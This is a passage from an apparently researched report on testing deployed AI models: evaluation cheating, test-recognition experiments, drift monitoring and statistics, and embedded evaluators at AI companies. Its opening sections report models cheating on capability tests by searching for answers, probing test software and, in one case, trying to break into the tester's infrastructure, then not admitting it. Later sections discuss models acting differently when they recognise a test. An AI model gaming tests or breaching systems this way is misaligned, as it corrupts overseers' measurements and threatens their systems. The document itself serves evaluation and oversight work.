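|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

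Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter more.

These are attempts to cheat. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated those results. It says, however, that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

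A model's score can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose that in 100 runs, a model finds 50 flags legitimately, obtains 14 by cheating, and fails without cheating 36 times. If the testers don't notice the cheating, they report 64%. If they count the cheats as failures, they report 50%, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly. If they discard the 14 runs, they report 50 out of 86, or 58%, which will be too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. The testers should report all three figures and, if they can, close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

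A model that finds the answer to a test online will look more capable than it is. This will make a vendor look worse than it should if it says the model is too weak to break into a network, but better if it sells the same model as a tool for finding security flaws.

AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. When it asked models about their cheating, they didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, and may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was little help in judging intent. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, but this model decides how much reasoning to write, so the missing reasoning doesn't prove concealment. The clearest evidence of a knowing violation comes from cases where a model considered whether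 an action would be cheating and then took it.

The most persistent attempt at cheating happened on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. A model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. Testers therefore have to protect their own machines as well as the accuracy of their scores. They catch cheating through manual review, which slows down every result.

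### Making a test harder to recognise

The simplest precaution is to test without telling the vendor, from accounts that look like any customer's. This limits what testers can study, because their accounts can be banned. When UK AISI worked with OpenAI, for example, account bans were switched off, so OpenAI had to know which accounts to exempt. Testers can combine the two approaches by searching for the worst case with the vendor's help and using a smaller unannounced sample to check whether customers get the same safeguards.

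Test requests should also resemble real traffic, as in Zhu and colleagues' identity test. Sending each question only once avoids obvious repetition but reduces statistical precision for each question, and testers who use real conversations have to remove personal details. Tests of safeguards are harder to disguise, because a request for nerve gas instructions looks suspicious however naturally someone words it, and a vendor's monitoring should react to it.

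To guard against tuning, testers can write new items, keep them private and replace some of them regularly. Writing 300 items at half an hour each takes 150 hours, not counting the time needed to check that they are as difficult as the old ones. With a closed model, the items also don't stay private for long, because the vendor receives each one the first time testers use it. Unless testers trust a promise from the vendor not to keep or train on their requests, they should assume the vendor knows every item they have used.

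### The same request in two forms

A paired test directly measures how much a system's recognition of a test changes the result. Testers send each request twice, once in a form that is easy to recognise as a test and once in a form that resembles ordinary use. They randomise the order, and the people who judge the answers don't know which form produced them.

Suppose testers do this with 300 forbidden requests and get these invented results.

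| | Disguised form succeeds | Disguised form fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable form succeeds | 6 | 6 |
| Recognisable form fails | 21 | 267 |

The attack success rate is 12/300, or 4%, for the recognisable form and 27/300, or 9%, for the disguised form. The difference is five percentage points. Only the 27 requests with different outcomes contribute to it, 21 in one direction and 6 in the other. With n pairs, its standard error is:

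√(21 + 6 − (21 − 6)²/n) / n

For n = 300, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points. Chatbots answer somewhat randomly, so some pairs would differ even if the form had no effect, but those pairs would split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 21 to 6 would then occur only about 0.6% of the time.

Detecting a small difference takes many calls. If 9% of pairs still had different outcomes, testers would need about 1,760 pairs, or 3,520 calls, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of two percentage points.

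Disguising a test may also affect the result for reasons other than whether the model recognizes the test. For example, a request in a long conversation may succeed because the model loses track of its rules, which would also happen with a real customer. The testers can check this with a third form of the test that keeps the disguised wording but adds a label announcing a safety test. If the label brings the rate from 9% back to about 4%, the model is likely responding to signs that it is being tested. If the rate stays at 9%, the disguised wording probably caused the difference.

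The result still doesn't reveal whether the provider, the developer or the model was responsible. For that, testers need further comparisons.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider reroutes audits | The same requests from a known tester's account and from an ordinary one | The known account gets better results |
| The developer tuned the system to a known test | Published items and new ones of equal difficulty, both in test format | The system does worse on the new items |
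| The model recognises tests | Labelled and unlabelled requests on a copy that the testers run themselves | The gap remains without the provider |

The last comparison requires downloadable weights. For a closed model, someone with internal access, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to run the comparison or check the routing logs. A provider could also reroute requests by format rather than by account, and the first comparison would not detect this.

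### Permission and secrecy

Unannounced tests can conflict with terms of service that restrict benchmarking, and a vendor that discovers one may reasonably mistake the tester for a criminal. Testers and vendors could agree on something like the EPA's letter, which told carmakers to expect extra tests without saying what they would be. A vendor might consent to a year of tests from accounts it can't identify, within written limits on what testers may attack. A lawyer acting for both sides could keep the list of accounts and confirm afterwards which alarms the testers had set off.

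The vendor would have to accept that its security staff will sometimes investigate a false emergency. It would also have to hide the accounts' identities from the staff who configure the safeguards. Testers without such an agreement can still work unannounced, but they take on legal risk and may lose their accounts.

Outsiders can't check a score based on secret test items. The testers might have chosen items that one vendor's product handles badly, or changed items after seeing the answers. To rule out such changes, they can publish a separate hash of each item before testing begins. When they retire an item, they can publish it with the answers, and anyone can confirm that it matches its hash. A second laboratory can rerun the current items under a confidentiality agreement, but each additional laboratory makes a leak more likely.

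Testers can also publish the rules for writing test items while keeping the items private, much as European regulators publish what makes a road trip valid. Another team could then write its own set by the same rules. Similar results from the two sets would support a claim about ordinary use better than an exact repeat of the first set, which the developer might have seen by then. If the results differed, the teams would have to find out whether the system had changed or the rules had left too much to the writers' judgment.

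## When to test again, and how to compare the results

A vendor can change a system the day after testers finish testing it, so testers have to decide how long to rely on their result. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a large audit over 13 months and found that parts of it were out of date within a year. The audit measured bias in investment decisions, but tests of attacks and refusals have the same problem.

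### One model, audited twice

Facchini asked language models to act as a venture capitalist who reads a start-up's pitch, decides whether to invest and names an amount in euros. In most of the study, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name and university varied. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. The 36 names signalled the founder's gender and one of six origins.

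The study ran in three waves, on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and five weeks after that. Each run covered 216 founder profiles, each sent 25 times, for 5,400 calls. With several models, and six different pitches in the last wave, the total was 248,400 calls.

A year after the first wave, only one of its four models could still be accessed in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Facchini sent exactly the same prompts as before to the remaining model, the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

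The table gives some of the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the average amounts for two groups divided by the standard deviation.

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name instead of white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university instead of US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
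| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The premium for an elite university fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A joint test of nine such effects gave p = 0.005, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 200 times.

The October run helps show how much the model varies over a short time. Its elite premium moved by 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 in a year. However, Facchini repeated the test only once per model, which is too little to estimate normal variation. Other models varied more, and the premium for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in the same five weeks, so even monthly testing might be too infrequent for some models.

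### Thousands of calls but only 36 names

The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant when calls are the unit of analysis (p = 0.029) but not when names are (p = 0.585). Both p-values are corrected for testing nine effects.

The per-call test checks whether the model would again show a smaller premium for the same 36 names. Facchini could measure that quite precisely with 5,400 calls in each wave. The per-name test checks whether the premium would also have fallen for founders with other names. In this test, each name supplies only one observation, the change in its own premium, and those changes varied from name to name. Testers face the same clustering problem when they repeat attack prompts.

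The per-name result doesn't show that the premium stayed the same. Even before the correction, the smallest change that test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.18, so it would usually miss a fall of 0.10. A separate test ruled out a change of 0.20 or more. An investment fund would care most about the per-name question, because its applicants will have thousands of different names.

The missing version record is a more serious limit. In 2025 Facchini's program didn't save the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 gave the 2025 answers is the code that requested it. Facchini therefore claims only that the identifier returned something different a year later, and doesn't say why. One possible reason, according to OpenAI's documentation, is that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which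 can alter the same model's output. Facchini also wrote the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two waves, so the result (p = 0.005) still needs to be confirmed by a study that sets its hypotheses before collecting data.

### Yearly audits and event-based tests

The simplest schedule is a fixed interval. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) gives July 2023 as the start of enforcement.

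A yearly deadline is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check a date. But an employer whose tool runs on someone else's language model could comply all year with an audit of a model that no longer exists. Facchini reviewed six companies' documentation and found that the promised notice for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although their policies set six. OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

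Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each thing as often as its rate of change requires. Auditors would review a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the API's behaviour continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and a safety configuration, and would automatically become invalid after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of a material change.

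Abraham and Bucknall try to define it with three triggers, each of which creates a different duty for the provider.

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or the system gains a dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount | Updated documentation |
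| Component | The provider changes a system prompt, filter, router or tool | Disclosure within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall's numerical thresholds are only illustrations. The triggers can't replace scheduled tests, because someone has to run the safety test to find out whether refusals have changed, and outsiders can't see most component changes unless the provider reports them. To limit how much systems are tuned to the fixed prompts, Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some secret.

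For a safety tester, updating the documentation is too weak a response to drift, because a system whose ordinary answers have shifted may also refuse less often. A few hundred attack prompts would be enough to detect a large drop in refusals.

A result can also become outdated while the system stays the same, because attack methods improve. Testers therefore need to retest when new attacks appear, as well as when new versions are released.

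### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose a safeguard becomes weaker at a random moment and stays that way. On average, the next scheduled test comes half an interval later. If each test independently misses the change with probability m, the expected number of misses before the first detection is m/(1 − m), and each miss costs another whole interval. So:

mean delay = interval × (1/2 + m/(1 − m))

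With a miss rate of 20%, the factor in brackets is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A yearly test then detects the change after nine months on average, and a monthly test of the same size detects it after about 23 days.

Twelve full-size tests cost twelve times as much as one, though. The next table divides a fixed budget of 1,200 independent attack attempts a year into different numbers of tests. The miss rates are for a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 5%, tested at the 5% significance level against a baseline the same size as each test. The last column assumes that nothing has changed and that the tests are independent.

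| Tests a year | Attempts per test | Miss rate | Mean delay | Chance of a false alarm within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 2% | 6.2 months | 5% |
| 2 | 600 | 19% | 4.4 months | 10% |
| 4 | 300 | 48% | 4.3 months | 19% |
| 12 | 100 | 79% | 4.2 months | 46% |

Going from one test to two saves almost two months. Testing more often than that brings hardly any gain and many more false alarms, because each test becomes too small to detect the change reliably.

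The formula also underestimates the delay when the tests have blind spots. If the test prompts don't exercise the part of the system that changed, every test will miss the change and the delay has no limit. A temporary change can also begin and end between two tests.

### One letter an hour

Testers can check much more often if they only want to know whether anything has changed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these values. Almost any change to the model's weights will shift the values slightly, even if the reply stays the same.

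Log probabilities also fluctuate when the model hasn't changed, because the provider batches each request with other customers' requests and runs requests on different processors. The method therefore calculates each token's mean log probability in an earlier and a later set of samples, then averages the absolute differences between these means over all tokens. Testers then reshuffle the samples between the two sets, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to see whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

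With ten samples on each side, a test uses 28 input tokens and 20 output tokens. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test. It could detect a single step of extra training. One call an hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, while sampling for Gao and colleagues' test at the same rate would cost $146.

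Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24 and raised an alarm only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, nearly all serving models with freely available weights. At that rate, an endpoint would have slightly less than one suspected change a year.

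Nobody knows how many of the 37 flagged changes were real or how many changes the rule missed. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. A limit of 12 standard deviations should prevent most false alarms but will also hide smaller changes. Some alarms don't matter for safety. For example, the tokens once changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text.

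If log probability tracking detects no change, that is weak evidence that a safeguard still works. If a vendor removed a filter that screens requests, the model behind it would respond to the prompt "x" exactly as before. Facchini notes that in July 2026 Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same weights. A check of the model alone could not have detected that change. Log probability tracking works best as a trigger for a proper test, as its inventors propose.

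Many services can't be tracked this way. Of the 710 endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues propose another method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). They look for prompts where two or more first tokens are equally likely. A small change to the model can make one of these tokens more likely than the others, so the tester only needs to track which tokens come back. They report that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

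### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm

Frequent testing creates a statistical problem. If testers check a safeguard every week at the 5% significance level and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

Evaluators who test an unchanged system every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year. They could set the level for each test at about 0.1%, which would keep the yearly chance of a false alarm near 5%, but each test would then detect very few real changes. They would also ignore a run of slightly bad weeks, which may be better evidence of a change than one very bad week.

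A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week. Suppose testers make 100 independent attack attempts a week, the success rate has been 2%, and they want to catch a rise to 5%. Each week they update a running total:

new total = old total + successes − 3.3, or zero if that is negative

The 3.3 lies between the two successes expected at the old rate of 2% and the five expected at the new rate of 5%. It is rounded from 100 × ln(0.98/0.95) / [ln(0.98/0.95) + ln(0.05/0.02)] ≈ 3.28. While the rate stays at 2%, the total keeps falling back to zero, but at 5% it grows by about 1.7 a week.

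The testers raise an alarm when the total passes 6.6. This limit is ln(520) divided by the same denominator, 0.947, and it guarantees an average of at least 520 weeks, or ten years, between false alarms.

| Week | Successes in 100 attempts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 7 | 5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

None of these weekly results would be significant at the 5% level on its own. After the rate rises to 5%, the total takes four to five weeks on average to reach the limit. The testers need a precise baseline, however, because if the rate had really been 3% all along, this rule would raise a false alarm roughly once a year.

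Anytime-valid tests let testers look at the results after every attempt and stop whenever they like. One such test is a series of bets against the claim that 2% of attacks succeed. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it by 2.5 (0.05/0.02) after each successful attack and by about 0.969 (0.95/0.98) after each failure. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which is 1, so the tester can't expect to win money. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. If the true rate is 5%, the stake will typically reach $20 after about 200 attempts.

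This method suits a first test of a claim, where the tester wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but it is worse at catching a later change. After 1,000 attempts at a true rate of 2%, the stake will typically have shrunk to a few millionths of a dollar and would need more than 900 attempts at the higher rate to recover. A CUSUM avoids this because its total never drops below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

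### A changed system or a better test

A product may do worse than last time simply because the testers have become better at attacking it. The Blacksmith team checked for this by also running the older Rowhammer attack on its own memory modules.

AI testers can build the same comparison into every wave. They need a frozen set of attack prompts that never changes, a fresh set that they write for each wave by the same rules, and a reference model. The reference should be a model with downloadable weights that the testers store and run on their own machine, so that no provider can change it. These results are invented:

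| Attack success rate | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, frozen set | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant, fresh set | 3% | 9% |
| Reference model, frozen set | 10% | 10% |
| Reference model, fresh set | 14% | 35% |

The success rate of fresh attacks on the assistant tripled from 3% to 9%, but it also rose sharply for the reference model, which can't have changed. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by a factor of about 3.2 for the assistant and 3.3 for the reference model. The new attacks are therefore better, and there is no sign that the vendor weakened the assistant. Customers still face the 9% rate, so the vendor should stop advertising 3%.

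Other patterns need other explanations.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The assistant does worse on both sets and the reference model doesn't change | The vendor weakened the system |
| The assistant does better on the frozen set only | The vendor blocked or trained on the old prompts |
| The assistant does worse on the fresh set only, and the reference model doesn't change | The new prompts happen to exploit a weakness of this assistant, or the change affects attacks that the frozen set lacks |
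| The reference model's result on the frozen set changes | Something changed in the testers' own software or judge |

Testers can separate the two explanations in the third row by sending the previous wave's fresh set again. If the assistant now does worse on those prompts too, it has probably changed. The reference model should be neither too weak nor too strong. If it already fails 99% of the time, for example, its failure rate can hardly rise when attacks improve.

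Many testers use a commercial language model as the judge that scores the answers, and its provider can change that model too. To keep scores comparable, testers can run a judge whose weights they have stored, or keep all the old answers and have the current judge score them again.

Facchini had no fixed reference model, but the other models partly served as one. Three of the five models retested after five weeks under the same name showed no change that remained significant after correction. A fault in the testing software would probably have affected them as well as Claude.

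The choice of measure can also create or hide a change. Between Mistral's old and new models, the elite premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in Cohen's d but fell from about €24,000 to €20,000 in money. The new model's amounts varied much less, so a smaller gap in euros became a larger number of standard deviations. With DeepSeek's models, the gap in amounts among funded founders shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders funded grew from 7 percentage points to 33. An auditor who looked only at amounts would have reported an improvement. Testers should save every raw answer so they can recalculate old results with a new measure.

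When a provider announces that it will replace a model, testers should run the old and new versions on the same day while both are available. Facchini could do this only for OpenAI's models. For the other three providers, the comparison can't separate the effect of the new model from other changes that may have happened over the year. Testers should also alternate between the systems and send the prompts in random order, because a model's behaviour may vary during a run. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite premium rose from 0.27 in the first half of one run to 0.42 in the second, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction.

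### A one-year plan for a deployed assistant

Suppose a vendor claims that at most 2% of attacks on its assistant succeed, and an outside laboratory wants to notice if the rate reaches 5%. The assistant is available through an API that returns log probabilities. The laboratory could plan its year like this:

| Test | When | Calls each time | Calls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-letter prompt with log probabilities | Every hour | 1 | 8,760 |
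| 100 attacks drawn at random from the frozen set | Every week | 100 | 5,200 |
| Full wave: 600 frozen attacks, 260 fresh attacks sent 5 times each, 300 ordinary requests | At the start and after 3, 6 and 9 months | 2,200 | 8,800 |
| Four extra repeats of the frozen set | At the start | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Adaptive attack on 20 goals, with up to 200 attempts at each | At the start and after 6 months | 4,000 | 8,000 |
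| Reserve for three unscheduled waves | After a trigger | 2,200 | 6,600 |
| Total | | | 39,760 |

The extra repeats provide a precise baseline for the weekly CUSUM. If that baseline is not 2%, the laboratory has to recalculate the values 3.3 and 6.6. If the correlation between repeats is 0.3, 260 fresh attacks with five repeats each should usually be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. The 300 ordinary requests are used to measure the false refusal rate. The laboratory also runs the same attacks on the reference model, which requires no paid calls.

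The laboratory should write down its alarm rules before it starts.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The log probabilities shift by more than 1.0 and by at least 12 standard deviations | Full wave within a week, with the latest fresh set |
| The weekly running total passes 6.6 | Full wave within a week, with the latest fresh set |
| A full wave shows a rise that is significant at the 5% level | Repeat the wave, and report a change only if the rise appears again |
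| The vendor announces a new filter, system prompt or tool | Full wave as soon as the change is live |
| The vendor announces that it will retire or redirect the model | Old and new versions on the same day, before the switch |
| Someone publishes a much stronger attack | Full wave with the new attack in the fresh set, on the assistant and the reference model |

This plan would catch some changes much faster than others. A large change to the model's weights should set off the hourly alarm within about a day, and a rise to 5% on the frozen attacks should set off the weekly alarm in four to five weeks. If only fresh attacks can reveal the problem, the average delay is a little over two months at a miss rate of 20%. A weakness that only an adaptive attacker would find could go undetected for six months or more.

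Most of the cost is staff time. Writing 600 frozen and 1,040 fresh prompts at half an hour each takes 820 hours, or about five months of full-time work. People also have to read the answers that the judge flags, perhaps five from each weekly test. A laboratory with less money could write fresh sets only at the start and after six months, which would save 260 hours. It should be more reluctant to drop the adaptive attacks, since nothing else in the plan can replace them.

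## Who tests, who pays and what follows a finding

Testing one AI assistant for a year can take an outside laboratory many months of staff time, which somebody has to pay for. Testers who depend on a vendor's money may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings, and so may unpaid testers who need the vendor to give them access again.

| Tester | Usual access | Usual source of money | Freedom to publish | Power to compel a fix |
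|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Ordinary accounts and paid APIs | Universities and research grants | High, within the law and the terms of service | None |
| Government institutes | Early versions, sometimes with safeguards off, by agreement with the vendor | Taxpayers | Moderate, because some details stay confidential | Usually none |
| Non-profit evaluators | APIs, early versions and sometimes internal documents | Donations, grants and sometimes fees from developers | Depends on the agreement | None |
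| Commercial auditors | Whatever the contract provides | The company they audit | Depends on the contract | They can refuse to certify |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like, at least in the proposals | The company, or their own funds | The company may redact some material | None, but some proposals let them go to the board |

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, can come from any of the other groups. Anthropic has hired a consulting firm for this work and discussed it with METR, a nonprofit.

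Hardly any of these testers can order a company to fix anything. The rest depend on publicity, a regulator or the vendor's goodwill, as did the university that tested Volkswagen's cars.

### Money and the fear of losing access

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations that developers cite in 75 system cards. The developers ran 68% of them. Outsiders ran the remaining 166 or so, sometimes with the developer's money. The same few evaluators and funders appear repeatedly. The map covers only what the parties disclose.

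California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" because they want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund the evaluators.

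A pool would solve only part of the problem if companies still chose which evaluators to admit. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but it also depends on their cooperation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Evaluators can deal with some personal ties themselves, as Apollo Research does by removing anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company.

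### Three proposals for working inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. METR had already tried the idea at both companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved, and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

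Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want evaluators to stay permanently. The evaluators would examine at least how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended throughout development. A serious incident or material change would prompt a separate investigation. A company that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason.

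Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including recommendations the company had not yet followed. The company could redact sensitive material but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would say whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. Eventually, evaluators could take the worst unresolved cases to a government.

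The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September, since signed by more than 100 people in a personal capacity. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators control what they write. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can publish their disagreements.
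3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without a filter, and the company has limited time and limited grounds to request redactions.
4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators can count on their funding continuing.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

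Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state why its models are safe and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each claim. Apollo restricts its proposal to scheming and warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings do not influence development decisions.

Apollo's approach makes it easiest to say what an assessment has established, because readers can compare each result with a particular claim. But evaluators who check only listed claims can miss dangers that nobody listed. Charnock and colleagues' continuous assessment gives evaluators more opportunity to find such dangers, and a company could adopt both approaches.

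The proposals share supporters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Stephen Casper and Markus Anderljung helped to write the GovAI paper and signed the Forum's letter, as did staff at METR and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that evaluates AI models. These evaluators know the practical difficulties, but they could also gain work from the policy.

Embedding evaluators in the organisations they assess can weaken their independence too. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and join the Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

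The setting may also affect how the models behave. Krywko describes an August experiment in which Transluce changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An embedded evaluator should therefore repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

### Accenture and the Forum's conditions

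Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the day the Forum published its letter. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will attack models, test safeguards and assess whether the models follow their intended goals.

Accenture already does business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

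| The Forum's condition | Anthropic's arrangement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two run a joint business group | No |
| Several evaluators | The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic is talking to METR and others | Promised |
| Openness | Evaluators may publish, but nobody has settled the reporting rules | Partly |
| Secure funding and no retaliation | Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long term | Not yet |
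| Access like that of senior risk staff | Access "comparable to an employee's" | Promised |

Accenture fails the first condition because of its joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture's consultants help customers adopt Claude, so a report that Claude's safeguards had failed could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, and nothing public suggests that the fee depends on the findings.

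Amodei says Anthropic won't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The company does reserve the right to remove legally privileged material, though privilege isn't among the Forum's permitted grounds for redaction. A company could make a damaging document privileged by routing it through its lawyers, so evaluators should at least say when they have had to leave out such a document.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for frontier AI evaluations, far more than most nonprofits could spend. Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice, and that the work is too important and urgent to wait for a settled way of funding it. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that METR and others may meanwhile test parts of the arrangement with their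 own money.

These are fair reasons to start with Accenture, and a large firm can better afford to lose a client than a small one can. But Accenture still isn't independent by the Forum's definition. Assigning it to another developer wouldn't necessarily help. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. A nonprofit without such ties could repeat a sample of Accenture's tests and publish any differences.

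### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three former employees describe the reasons OpenAI gave for dismissing them. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work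 and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. All three consider the reasons pretexts and say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

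The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. An employee could break a confidentiality rule while helping a legitimate investigation, particularly if nobody had agreed beforehand what the investigators were allowed to know. Whichever account is right, OpenAI employees now have reason to be careful around evaluators, who depend on employees to point out what is missing from the documents.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

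On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws mainly on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
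| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
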